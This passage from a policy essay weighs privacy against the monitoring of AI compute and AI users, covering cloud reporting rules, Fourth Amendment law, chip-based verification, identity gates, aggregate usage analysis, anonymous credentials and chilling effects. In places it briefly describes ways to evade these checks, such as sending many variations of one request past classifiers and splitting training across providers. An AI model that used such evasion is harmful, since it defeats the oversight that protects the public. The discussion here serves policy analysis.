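The US government came close to testing this distinction in January 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed a rule titled *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and ensure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer might train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

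The reports would have contained only usage records. Lu explains that they would have included the existence of a training run and the customer's name, address, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses. But the provider would first have had to decide which training runs to report, based partly on what the model might be able to do. The examples of malicious activity ranged from overloading a website to generating misinformation, and the Secretary of Commerce would have decided later how to judge a model's potential. A provider can't tell from a count of chips whether a model will be good at deceiving people, so Lu worries that providers would have had to examine customers' data.

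The proposal required a report only if the provider had "knowledge" of such a training run. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* points out that "knowledge" included being aware that a run was highly probable, which officials could infer from wilful blindness. A provider that avoided finding out what its customers were doing might therefore have broken the rule, which would have given nervous providers a reason to look. The rule would also have affected Americans slightly, since a provider can't identify its foreign customers without asking all its customers where they are from.

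The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" about the effect on people who value data privacy. Others predicted that honest AI developers would move to foreign providers, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Feldgoise and Dohmen's *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* supported the identity checks but advised the government to delay requiring reports on AI training until its allies had adopted similar rules.

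In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the training reports. The identity checks came from an order Trump had signed in the last days of his first term. The *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, lists the rule for these checks as proposed but not enacted.

Congress has since turned to export controls, which don't currently treat renting out a chip in an American data centre as an export. In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 to let the Commerce Department regulate such remote access (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). An earlier version also passed the House but stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

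*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an analysis of the bill of that name by the think tank IAPS, finds that the Senate text covers only rented infrastructure, while the House text also covers software services. The House text could therefore restrict freedom more, by letting officials control who may use an American AI model as well as who may rent thousands of chips.

### Would monitoring be a search?

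The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't stop a private company from searching its own servers unless the company is acting for the government. Courts use different tests to decide whether it is, but they give a lot of weight to the company's motive. Facebook satisfied one appeals court just by stating that it had an independent business reason to look for images of child abuse.

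Whether a company counts as a government agent also depends on what the law requires of it. An appeals court ruled that Google was not a government agent because federal law required it to report such images when it found them, but not to search for them. Lu thinks the 2024 proposal would have survived for the same reason, since it only required providers to report what they already knew. Her view may be too generous, because the proposal could have penalised wilful blindness. There is no public sign that providers inspect training data now, but if a law made them do so, courts might well treat them as government agents.

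The Fourth Amendment also protects people only where they have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Someone who encrypts her data clearly expects privacy, but courts haven't settled whether that expectation is reasonable for data in the cloud. Lu favours comparing encryption to a locked briefcase, whose owner keeps her constitutional rights in its contents. The legal scholar Orin Kerr rejected this comparison in 2001 because he thought encryption was more like writing in a foreign language, and the Constitution doesn't stop the police from translating a letter. His critics reply that anyone can learn a language, but nobody can guess a good encryption key. Lu adds that the Supreme Court has since become more protective of digital data. In 2014 it required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, partly because phones hold so much information.

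The main obstacle to Lu's argument is the third-party doctrine, under which people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In 1979, the Supreme Court applied it to the phone numbers a person dials, but distinguished these from the conversation. Lu compares usage records to the dialled numbers and encrypted content to the conversation. On this view, officials could collect records of a hospital's chip-hours without a warrant, but would need one to collect its scans.

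The Supreme Court narrowed the third-party doctrine after Lu wrote. *Chatrie v. United States* concerned a geofence warrant, which makes a company hand over data about the phones near a given place at a given time. In June 2026, the Court ruled that obtaining this data was a search even though the police got it from a company (WilmerHale, *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, 2026). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that people don't share private information with companies, in the doctrine's sense, "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

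*Chatrie* strengthens Lu's argument for protecting content. It also casts a little doubt on her view that usage records deserve less protection, because a phone's location is a business record too. But location may reveal a phone owner's religion or illness, while a company's chip-hours reveal almost nothing about anyone's private life. A court would probably still allow officials to count chips in bulk, but might object to a detailed log of one person's use of AI. The case doesn't settle either point, and ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) notes that it leaves other important questions to the lower courts.

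A provider could also use its terms of service to get customers' consent to searches. Courts disagree about whether this works. One held that a man had consented to Microsoft scanning his files when he accepted its terms. Another held that customers could still expect privacy in their emails even though the provider's terms let it access their information. The large cloud companies' terms say that customers control their own data, and don't announce any monitoring for the police, so Lu thinks they may not amount to consent. But customers could lose this protection if a company rewrote its terms, and one that depends on government contracts might do so at an official's request.

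### Factual reports and forced decryption

Lu expects American courts to allow compulsory reports of usage records, such as a customer's name and the number of chips she rented, because these are facts, like the calorie counts that courts usually allow governments to require. A law might face stricter scrutiny if it forced the provider to judge whether a customer's model could be used maliciously. A regulator could avoid this problem by requiring reports on every run above a fixed compute threshold, whatever the model was for.

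A law might also order a provider to write software that decrypts customers' data. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2016 to make Apple write a program to bypass the security of a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple argued that this would be compelled speech, but the FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never ruled on that argument.

Lu thinks Apple's argument is even stronger for cloud providers. She relies on the encryption cases of the 1990s, which treated some code as speech. She argues that a provider's security software expresses its views on privacy, so forcing the provider to build a back door would make it contradict its own promises. She believes such a law would fail strict scrutiny, because it would expose everyone's data to find a few dangerous projects, whose developers could protect their data in other ways.

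Lu's free-speech argument is the weaker half of her case. Almost any product feature expresses a view if the company advertises it, but a carmaker that advertises silent electric cars could hardly refuse to fit a warning sound on free-speech grounds. Some commentators therefore argue that code which only performs a function isn't speech. Lu's other objection, that a back door would expose everybody's data, doesn't depend on free-speech law, and legislators could accept it even if judges didn't.

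Lu recommends that governments limit reports to usage records with objective definitions. She admits that the scheme becomes less useful as regulators receive less information. Engineers have tried to reduce this loss by finding ways to learn more about a computation without reading its contents.

### Hours of use and patterns of work

The simplest method is to add up chip-hours. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim in which a computing provider tracks each customer's total and sets warnings at fractions of the legal threshold. If the threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, the provider might do nothing until a customer had used 35 million chip-hours, about half of what a training run of that size takes. An inspector would then learn who was using very large amounts of computing power, but not whether they were training a chatbot or forecasting the weather.

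Workload classification tries to identify the type of work chips are doing from the outside. Training an AI model produces a characteristic pattern of electricity use, network traffic and memory activity, which software can learn to recognise. In one test, classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. The inspector learns the type of work but not what the model is for.

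An accuracy of 95% may still produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 large jobs a month, of which 500 are AI training, and the classifier gets 5% of each kind wrong. It would correctly flag 475 training jobs and wrongly flag 475 others. Half the regulator's questions would then go to customers doing other work, such as climate modelling. The test also involved only customers who weren't trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically measured how well classification works on customers who are trying to hide their training.

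### Checks built into the chip

A chip can also reveal roughly where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within two milliseconds proves the chip is less than 300 kilometres away. An owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but couldn't make it seem nearer without copying the key or moving the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

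The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced AI chips sold abroad. The checks are meant to catch smuggling, so they would mainly burden foreign buyers. But a manufacturer might find it cheaper to build the same mechanism into every chip. Location checks reveal little about anyone when the chip is in a data centre, but they would track the owner of a laptop if its graphics card had the mechanism.

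The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what a chip has been training. As Ansari describes it, the scheme combines records made by the chip with an earlier idea called proof of learning:

1. While a model trains, software built into the chip occasionally saves a snapshot of its weights. It also computes a fingerprint of each snapshot, which the chip stores or sends to a server the inspectors trust.
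2. Inspectors choose some chips at random and collect their fingerprints.
3. The developer declares which training run each snapshot belongs to, and which data and settings produced it.
4. A computer starts from one snapshot, re-runs a short segment of the training, and checks that the result matches the next snapshot.

If the developer has lied about the training run, the results of the re-run shouldn't match the developer's. The inspector learns whether the declared run is genuine and, if so, how large it was. But the re-run needs the real weights and training data, which might include medical records. Shavit suggests doing it on a neutral cluster that both sides trust, because zero-knowledge proofs are too inefficient at this scale, so the scheme's privacy depends on that cluster.

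Random inspection works well against large training runs. If somebody used 1,000 of a country's 100,000 data-centre chips for a forbidden run, checking 300 chips at random would give a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,000. If the run needed only ten chips, the chance would fall to 3%, and inspectors would have to check about 26,000 chips to get back to 95%. More efficient training, which needs fewer chips, would therefore make the scheme more intrusive as well as less reliable.

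Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are the most ambitious proposal. A second processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed case and monitors all the chip's instructions and data. It could count operations, record fingerprints of the training data, or prove that the chip has not done something. If anyone opens the case, the processor erases its secrets and may permanently disable the chip. An inspector could learn only the answer to an agreed question, such as whether a training run stayed below a limit.

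The same hardware could enforce rules, for example by making the chip stop working unless its owner regularly renewed a licence. In a similar design from the research organisation RAND, a chip whose licence expires slows to 1% of its normal speed. A FlexHEG might therefore reveal less than an ordinary bill but give officials far more power, because they could switch off the machine. In Pettit's terms, whoever issues the licences dominates everyone who owns a chip, even if they never refuse anyone. The designers suggest requiring a majority of a group of governments to approve certain licences. That would restrain any one government in the group, but people in other countries would still depend on foreign permission.

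| Method | What the inspector learns | What stays hidden | Readiness, according to Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours and billing records | Who uses a lot of computing, and how much | The kind of work and all content | Deployable now |
| Workload classification | Whether the work looks like AI training | The model's purpose and all content | Deployable now if customers cooperate; near-term if they try to evade it |
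| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | What the chip does | Near-term in software; needs research if the hardware must resist tampering |
| Stored training snapshots | Whether a declared training run is genuine | Data and weights, if the neutral cluster is secure | Needs research |
| FlexHEGs | Answers to agreed questions about the computation | Everything else, if the design works | Needs research |

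### How ready the methods are

Ansari's survey rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a scale from deployable to speculative. It finds that the mechanisms a treaty between rival states would need most are the least mature. Billing records, export controls and physical inspections work today, while secure counters inside chips and hardware off-switches still need research. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed those counters for debugging, and owners could interfere with them. Secure versions could take leading chip companies 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to matter.

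A government that wanted to monitor computing now would therefore have to rely mostly on the less intrusive methods. These should be enough to find a company that isn't hiding, which helps enforce the duties on large developers, but they could miss someone determined to cheat.

Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) applies a similar scale to inference, when people use a finished model. It rates 15 of its 20 mechanisms as deployable, meaning only that major providers already use the underlying technology. For example, providers already count the text each request produces, record which account sent it, and limit how many requests an account can make. Using a TEE to prove which model produced an answer is a near-term prospect, while zero-knowledge proofs need more research. None of the mechanisms would be adequate against a capable state running the model itself. The ratings also depend on judgement,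 and a second person who independently rated seven of the mechanisms agreed on five.

How easily a monitoring mechanism can be introduced is a poor guide to whether a government should use it, because the easiest ones to introduce at this stage can be the most intrusive. Recording every request reveals what a person asked for and when, which is more intrusive than recording a company's training run. Ansari notes that the law on monitoring at this stage is much less developed than the technology.

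### What metering misses

Cloud records don't cover people who own their chips, so a company with its own data centre has to report its own training. Electricity use can reveal a very large site, but it is much less helpful for finding a small one. BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, roughly as much as 120 American homes. A regulator who investigated every building that used this much would visit many ordinary businesses.

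Developers can also spread training over several places. According to Ansari's survey of hardware mechanisms, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers on different continents, connected by the ordinary internet. It is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier training. Milton Mueller argues that computing for AI is simply distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of the world's computers. He would be right if frontier training moved out of large data centres, but it hasn't yet.

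A developer might instead divide a run among several cloud providers, each of which would see only part of it. The providers could detect such a run by sharing their records, but this would create a central register of who computes what, the kind of tool that Sastry and his colleagues feared officials might misuse. Sharing only the records of customers who had reached, say, a tenth of the threshold would catch many divided runs and leave out nearly everyone else, but it would miss a run divided into more than ten parts.

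The main limit of counting training compute is that it does not measure harm from models that already exist. Adapting a published model typically takes less than 1% of the computing used to train it, and running one takes far less still. Developers can also transfer abilities from a large model to a small one, or get better answers from the same model by letting it compute for longer. During the Hugging Face break-in, a meter would have shown only that OpenAI was using many chips, as it does every day.

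## Identity checks and the monitoring of users

Finding misuse of a finished model requires screening what people write or asking who they are, because counting chips can't reveal that somebody is asking a chatbot how to break into a water company. OpenAI and Anthropic already take both measures, mostly without being legally required to.

### What companies ask for and keep

Anthropic asks some users of its Claude models for a live selfie and a passport, driving licence or national identity card. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, a request may appear when a user tries to use certain capabilities, during routine platform checks, or for other safety and legal reasons. Users can't predict from this when they will have to identify themselves, and Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* noted that the company's privacy policy is no clearer. According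 to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), Anthropic said in June 2026 that the checks affected a small subset of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned, and gave those users a way to appeal. By late August, it was also verifying businesses.

An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the documents. Anthropic can look at them, for instance to review an appeal, but says it doesn't copy them or use them to train models. The policy also covers facial geometry templates, which are measurements of a user's face and, unlike a password, can't be changed if stolen. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* points out that some state laws may treat these templates as biometric data.

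Anthropic collects much less when it only needs to know someone's age. Its *Age assurance on Claude* says the company never sees the user's document or picture and receives only a pass or a fail. OpenAI also asks some users for government identification, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* warns that the company can't make exceptions.

The companies' records of conversations reveal far more than a passport does. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, when a consumer deletes a conversation with Claude, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days. But if an automated system flags the conversation as a violation, the company may keep the conversation for two years and the system's score for seven. If the system was wrong, the bad score could therefore stay on file for five years after the company deletes the conversation that would clear the user.

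Classifiers do most of this screening, but they check one request at a time, and some misuse is visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one request, hoping one will get through. In June 2026, Anthropic therefore began keeping business customers' conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, including those of customers whose contracts had promised that it would keep nothing. By default, no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers may do so in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access.

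OpenAI has tried to find such patterns without holding the text. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which business customers' conversations stay on computers that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's computers, encrypted with a key that only the customer has. Software looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI only the type of problem and its severity. OpenAI's staff can't read a conversation even when the software flags it, except for suspected images of child sexual abuse, which the law requires the company to report. A customer who contests a decision can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text.

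In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* contrasted OpenAI's system with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Anthropic has since announced a similar system. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that business customers will be able to keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, and that some may use the newer models without any retention until that system is ready. These are the companies' own descriptions, and a malicious customer has good reason to tamper with records it holds. Still, the designs show that companies can look for patterns of misuse without building a central archive.

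The arrangements are for businesses, though. A hospital can refuse to buy a model until the company protects its patients' records, but a patient who describes the same illness to a chatbot at home has no bargaining power. A legislature could require the same protection for consumers.

### Studying use in aggregate

A company may also want to know what people in general do with its models, which doesn't require anyone to read particular conversations. Anthropic built a tool for this, which it presented in Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) and renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe its main stages:

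1. A small language model reads each conversation and notes what the user wanted, leaving out names and other identifying details.
2. Software groups conversations whose notes are similar, and discards groups with too few conversations or users.
3. A larger model reads a sample of notes from each remaining group and writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
4. Another model grades each summary for private information, so that the system can withhold the ones that reveal too much.

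An analyst might learn that 2% of conversations are about disputes with landlords without reading any of those conversations. The company can also use the tool to discover a new kind of misuse and learn where it needs a safeguard, without learning which users to suspect.

In spring 2026, Anthropic let research teams from Stanford, Oxford and the nonprofit METR use the tool to study about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers saw only categories and percentages, and could publish findings that embarrassed the company. The Stanford team found that over half of the conversations it studied involved tasks with serious consequences, so a leak of such conversations could do considerable harm.

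*Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, warns that several stages might miss the same private fact, and that a summary could expose something sensitive about a community without identifying any member of it. In tests on a local copy with invented medical chats, Annamalai and colleagues showed that the tool could leak a patient's medical history in up to 65% of cases, despite its layered protections. Auditors from Imperial College London, whom Anthropic engaged for the pilot, couldn't identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues think that audit assumed too weak an attacker, and that only a formal guarantee is enough. Differential privacy offers such a guarantee.

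### Gates around dangerous capabilities

A company can check only the people who want its most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI began doing this for cybersecurity in February 2026. Its current programme, Daybreak, has three levels of access.

| Level | Who can get it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any user | Reviewing and repairing one's own code, with normal refusals |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved adults and organisations | Defensive work such as analysing malware, with fewer refusals on some models |
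| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations only | Authorised break-in tests and building exploits, with access to specialised models |

An individual who wants Blue access needs a paid account, a physical security key and an identity check, and OpenAI may still turn her down. Blue doesn't change what she can do with the most capable models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Like OpenAI's programme, Anthropic's has three tiers and offers individuals only one of them, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*. Anthropic was much stricter at first. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model, while OpenAI was already widening its programme.

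These gates affect very few users, which is their great advantage. Their weakness is that they give the company wide discretion. OpenAI considers factors such as an applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a phrase that could justify almost any decision. An independent researcher who had embarrassed OpenAI by finding flaws in its products would depend on its goodwill for access, which is domination in Pettit's sense. Published criteria, written reasons for refusals and appeals to somebody outside the company would reduce OpenAI's power over applicants without letting in more attackers.

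### Why checks work better at a narrow gate

Suppose a company's chatbot has 1.2 billion users, 1,200 of whom want to cause serious harm. A detector recognises 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Now suppose the company runs the same detector only on the 100,000 people who apply for a dangerous capability, ten of whom are malicious.

| | All users | Applicants only |
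|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1.2 billion | 100,000 |
| Malicious people | 1,200 | 10 |
| Malicious people flagged | 1,188 | About 10 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 1.2 million | About 100 |
| Chance that a flagged person is malicious | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 11 |

For both groups, a flag from the detector multiplies the odds that someone is malicious by 990, which is 99% divided by 0.1%. For an ordinary user, those odds start at about one to a million and rise only to about one to 1,000. For an applicant, they start at about one to 10,000 and rise to about one to ten.

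If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each flag, reviewing the flags from screening everyone would take about 300,000 hours, or a year's work for some 170 full-time employees. Reviewing only the flagged applicants would take less than 30 hours. A large company could afford to screen everyone, but the loss of privacy would be more serious than the expense, because strangers would read the conversations of the 1.2 million innocent people the detector had flagged, including many doctors, novelists and worried parents.

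If a second detector's mistakes were unrelated to the first's, only about 1,200 innocent users would remain flagged, alongside 1,176 malicious ones. The number of innocent users would probably be higher in practice, because a toxicologist who sets off the first detector by asking about poisons will probably set off the second for the same reason.

The gate in the example catches only ten of the 1,200 malicious users. The other 1,190 still have the ordinary model, so the gate protects people only if that model reliably refuses the dangerous tasks and no open-weight model can do them instead. A patient attacker might also get through with a stolen identity or a job at an approved firm. The error rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. At any given error rate, a narrow gate still does better than screening all users if malicious people are more common among applicants than among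 all users. That is likely, because attackers have more reason than most people to want the capability.

### The case against know-your-customer rules

Most of these checks are still company policy, but legislators could make them compulsory, as they have for banks. In November 2026, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published an essay against broad know-your-customer rules for AI. The essay lists eight premises behind such rules and disputes all but the first. Its example is a rule that would require an AI company to track every customer doing "cyber-related" work, ask what the work involves, and keep logs for at least 30 days.

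No one disputes that Americans may normally do business without the government telling them what records to keep. A supporter of the rules can accept this, since it only determines who has to justify a change. But this default is less reassuring for AI than for most trades, because AI companies already store a great deal by choice.

The next premise is that some classes of transaction are especially risky. Cato objects that regulators couldn't separate dangerous cyber work from routine work, so their rules would cover both, and good engineers would move to another field. But OpenAI already separates them roughly by task. Anyone can ask its model to repair code, but only approved organisations can get its full help with building an exploit. A law could require identity checks for a few capabilities like exploit-building without having to define "cyber-related".

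Supporters must also assume that other remedies are inadequate. Cato lists heavier penalties, better-funded investigators and stronger security, and complains that nobody has tested these properly. This argument is convincing for ordinary fraud, but weaker for a foreign intelligence service, which no American penalty will deter, or for a catastrophe that a government can't let happen just to test other remedies.

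Cato examines the premise that enforcement requires detailed knowledge of customers, using banks as an example. American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, with the customer's name, address and identification number. Cato says that in a single year compliance with the system cost $59 billion, and that the system produced 28 million reports but only 275 investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency.

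The figure of 28 million reports is about right. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives them, counted 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 fiscal year, and smaller categories add to that total. The $59 billion is an estimate of private spending and is much harder to confirm. The Government Accountability Office studied 11 banks in 2020 and found yearly costs ranging from about $14,000 to $21 million, with small banks spending the most relative to their size.

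The 275 investigations are a poor measure of what the reports achieve, because investigators can use a bank report in a case about something else. The IRS's criminal investigators say that in more than four-fifths of the cases they recently recommended for prosecution, the main suspect appeared in a bank report, though they might have caught many of those suspects without the reports. The Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that law enforcement had looked at only about one in 20 of the cash reports filed over ten years. These figures support Cato's view that the system collects far more than anyone needs, but they don't show that it is useless.

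The rules also assume that a company can tell exactly which customers are dangerous. Cato imagines a tester hired by a rural hospital and a member of a ransomware gang typing the same request, and says nobody could tell them apart without knowing more about them. This is a strong objection to monitoring requests, but it is also the best argument for checking identities before granting access, because the hospital can confirm that it hired the tester. Cato answers that criminals will lie, or will split their work among several accounts and providers, as people split cash deposits to stay under $10,000. Requiring a document and a physical key for each account makes this slower and more expensive, though not impossible.

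Another premise is that companies won't collect unnecessary information or misuse what they have. Cato warns that descriptions of thousands of customers' security work would show a thief where American companies are vulnerable. The best response is for companies to collect less. They can record that someone passed a check and discard the documents, and they can leave the logs with the customer. They might not do this unless a law requires it, so any legislature that imposes identity checks should also limit what companies keep.

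The last two premises are that detection leads to enforcement and that enforcement benefits the public. Cato doubts both, because many attackers live abroad and understaffed agencies may pursue start-ups instead. But a company can protect the public by refusing access, which requires no prosecutor and works against attackers abroad. Cato also fears that the rules would entrench large companies, drive users to open-weight models, and turn AI companies into agents of the government. The first two dangers are much smaller if the rules cover only a few capabilities. The third could help customers in court, because the Fourth Amendment would then restrict the companies' searches too.

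Cato accepts identity checks when a company gives a small group early access to its most capable systems. The remaining disagreement is about how far to extend the checks beyond that group, and the base rates support not extending them far.

### Proving one fact without giving a name

An anonymous credential would let a person use a restricted AI model without identifying herself to the AI company. Suppose a toxicologist wants to use a restricted biology model. The company needs to know that she is qualified, and her professional body already knows who she is.

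1. **Issue.** She proves her identity and qualifications to the professional body, which agrees to give her a credential.
2. **Blind signature.** Her phone invents a random serial number, disguises it, and sends the disguised version to the professional body. The body signs it without learning the serial number. Her phone then removes the disguise, leaving a valid signature on the real number.
3. **Presentation.** She sends the AI company the serial number and the signature. The company checks the signature with the body's public key and learns only that a qualified toxicologist is asking.
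4. **Revocation.** If she loses her licence, the professional body needs a way to cancel a credential whose serial number it has never seen.

The cryptographer David Chaum proposed blind signatures in 1982. This example uses small numbers to show how they work. The professional body publishes the numbers 33 and 3, and keeps the number 7 secret. The body signs a number by raising it to the power of 7 and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. The toxicologist's phone picks the serial number 5 and the disguise 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends the 7. The body signs it and returns 28. The phone divides 28 by the disguise and gets 14, which is the signature the body would have put on 5. Anyone can check this with the published numbers, because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 after dividing by 33. The body saw only the 7 that the phone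 sent, which could have come from almost any serial number with a suitable disguise. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so that nobody can work out the secret number.

Even if the AI company and the professional body compared their records, they couldn't match the signature to the toxicologist, unless very few people had applied. The simplest way to revoke credentials is to make them expire after, say, a week, and to stop issuing new ones to anyone who has lost her licence. With more advanced credentials, the holder uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that hers isn't on a list of cancelled ones.

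Complete anonymity would prevent a company from noticing an attacker who sends hundreds of variations of one request. A credential can solve this by giving its holder a different fixed pseudonym at each company. Each company could then connect her requests and ban her without knowing her name, and two companies couldn't tell that they had the same customer. But the credential doesn't hide what she writes, her internet address or her payment card, any of which might identify her.

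Many mobile driving licences can reveal one fact about the holder, such as their age, without revealing the rest. The main obstacle to using such credentials at present is that companies don't ask for them. Anthropic's identity check even rejects mobile driving licences.

### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that proves only that its holder is a real person. Each issuer would give a person just one credential, and the holder would have a different pseudonym on each website, so that neither the websites nor the issuer could track her across them. The main purpose is to stop one person from running thousands of fake accounts. The credential could also make bans more effective, because someone an AI company had banned couldn't return under another email address.

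A personhood credential doesn't show what its holder intends, so a terrorist could get one as easily as anyone else. People could also sell or lend theirs. If a million people in poor countries each sold a credential for $20, a buyer could have a million apparently human accounts for $20 million, a price some governments would consider cheap.

The issuer's power is a bigger worry for freedom. If most websites required a credential, a government that issued them could exclude a dissident from public life by refusing her one. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues want several issuers for this reason, but then each person could hold several credentials. An attacker with one from each of ten issuers could be banned nine times and still return. People who lack documents or refuse a biometric scan might get no credential. World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to prove that they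 are human, and regulators in Kenya and Spain have ordered it to stop collecting scans.

These problems are manageable while the credential is optional, for example as a way to get a free account without giving a phone number, but they become serious if people need the credential to read or ask anything.

### Evidence for chilling effects

Identity checks and stored conversations can also deter people from asking lawful questions, even when no detector flags them. The best evidence comes from the period after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how extensively the US government was monitoring the internet. *Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views fell by roughly 20% to 30% after the revelations, while traffic to comparison articles did not fall in the same way. Some of the drop may have another cause, such as fading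 interest after the Boston Marathon bombing that April.

Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* found a smaller effect on Google, where searches for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the government fell by a few per cent. Neither study had data on individuals, so they can't show who stopped searching or why.

An experiment can isolate the cause better. In *Under Surveillance*, Stoycheff (2016) reminded some participants that the government might be monitoring them, then asked all of them whether they would comment on a post about American air strikes. The reminder made people less willing to speak if they thought most others disagreed with them, and the effect was strongest among those who considered the surveillance justified. But the participants only predicted what they would do.

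Other evidence suggests that the effect can fade. *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (Preibusch, 2015) found that public interest in privacy rose only briefly and that few people changed their habits for long. There is little direct evidence about chatbots. They might produce a stronger reaction than search engines because people tell them more, or a weaker one because using them feels like a private conversation. Even a small effect would be significant at this scale. If 3% of 1.2 billion users each avoided one lawful question, 36 million questions would go unasked because of a detector meant to find 1,200 people.

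### Age checks and *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*

American courts used to take such deterrence seriously. In the case about political mail from foreign governments, the Supreme Court thought that merely having to return a card to request the mail would frighten some people out of reading it. The Court was much more favourable to identity checks in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025.

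Texas requires websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Visitors can use government identification or other records, and the website may not keep the identifying information. The Supreme Court upheld the law by six votes to three under intermediate scrutiny. Justice Clarence Thomas reasoned that a state may keep such material from children and therefore may require age checks, as it does for alcohol. He considered the burden on adults incidental and found that they had no constitutional right to avoid the check. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, thought the law restricted adults' speech because of its content and should face strict scrutiny. She emphasised how reluctant people would be to give a pornographic website their identity.

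*Paxton* would give a legislature only weak support for requiring identification for all chatbots, because the ruling depended on material that children have no right to see, and most of what a chatbot writes is lawful reading at any age. A Mississippi law that requires social media companies to verify users' ages is a closer comparison. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce the law while a lawsuit against it continued, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that it was probably unconstitutional.

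An identity check required only for a tool that finds and exploits software flaws would be easier to defend. The government could argue that it was regulating what the tool does to other people's computers, and people who didn't want to identify themselves could still ask the ordinary model almost anything.

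## Protecting likely targets instead of restricting people

When a hospital repairs a flaw in its software, it blocks attacks that rely on that flaw without needing to know who might attempt them. This works even against someone who runs a downloaded model at home, whom an identity check can't stop. A government could therefore concentrate on making attacks fail and leave people free to use AI without explaining themselves. This strategy works only if defenders can act faster than dangerous abilities spread.

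### The case for resilience

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, calls his version of the strategy d/acc, which he defines as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin 2025, *d/acc*). He wants technology to advance quickly, but wants people to favour inventions that help them defend themselves over inventions that help them do harm. Decentralisation matters because some defences, such as Bostrom's preventive policing, give officials new power over the people they protect. A family that buys an air filter gets some protection from a virus without giving any official that power.

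The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a similar view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because a single leak can defeat it and because it concentrates power in the companies allowed to have the technology. They prefer resilience, meaning overlapping defences that limit the damage when something goes wrong. They also point out that a model often can't recognise misuse. A salesman and a fraudster could make the same request for a persuasive email to an accountant, but the accountant's email provider can check the sender and the links. This argument is weaker when the request itself is suspicious, such as a request for instructions to make a nerve agent.

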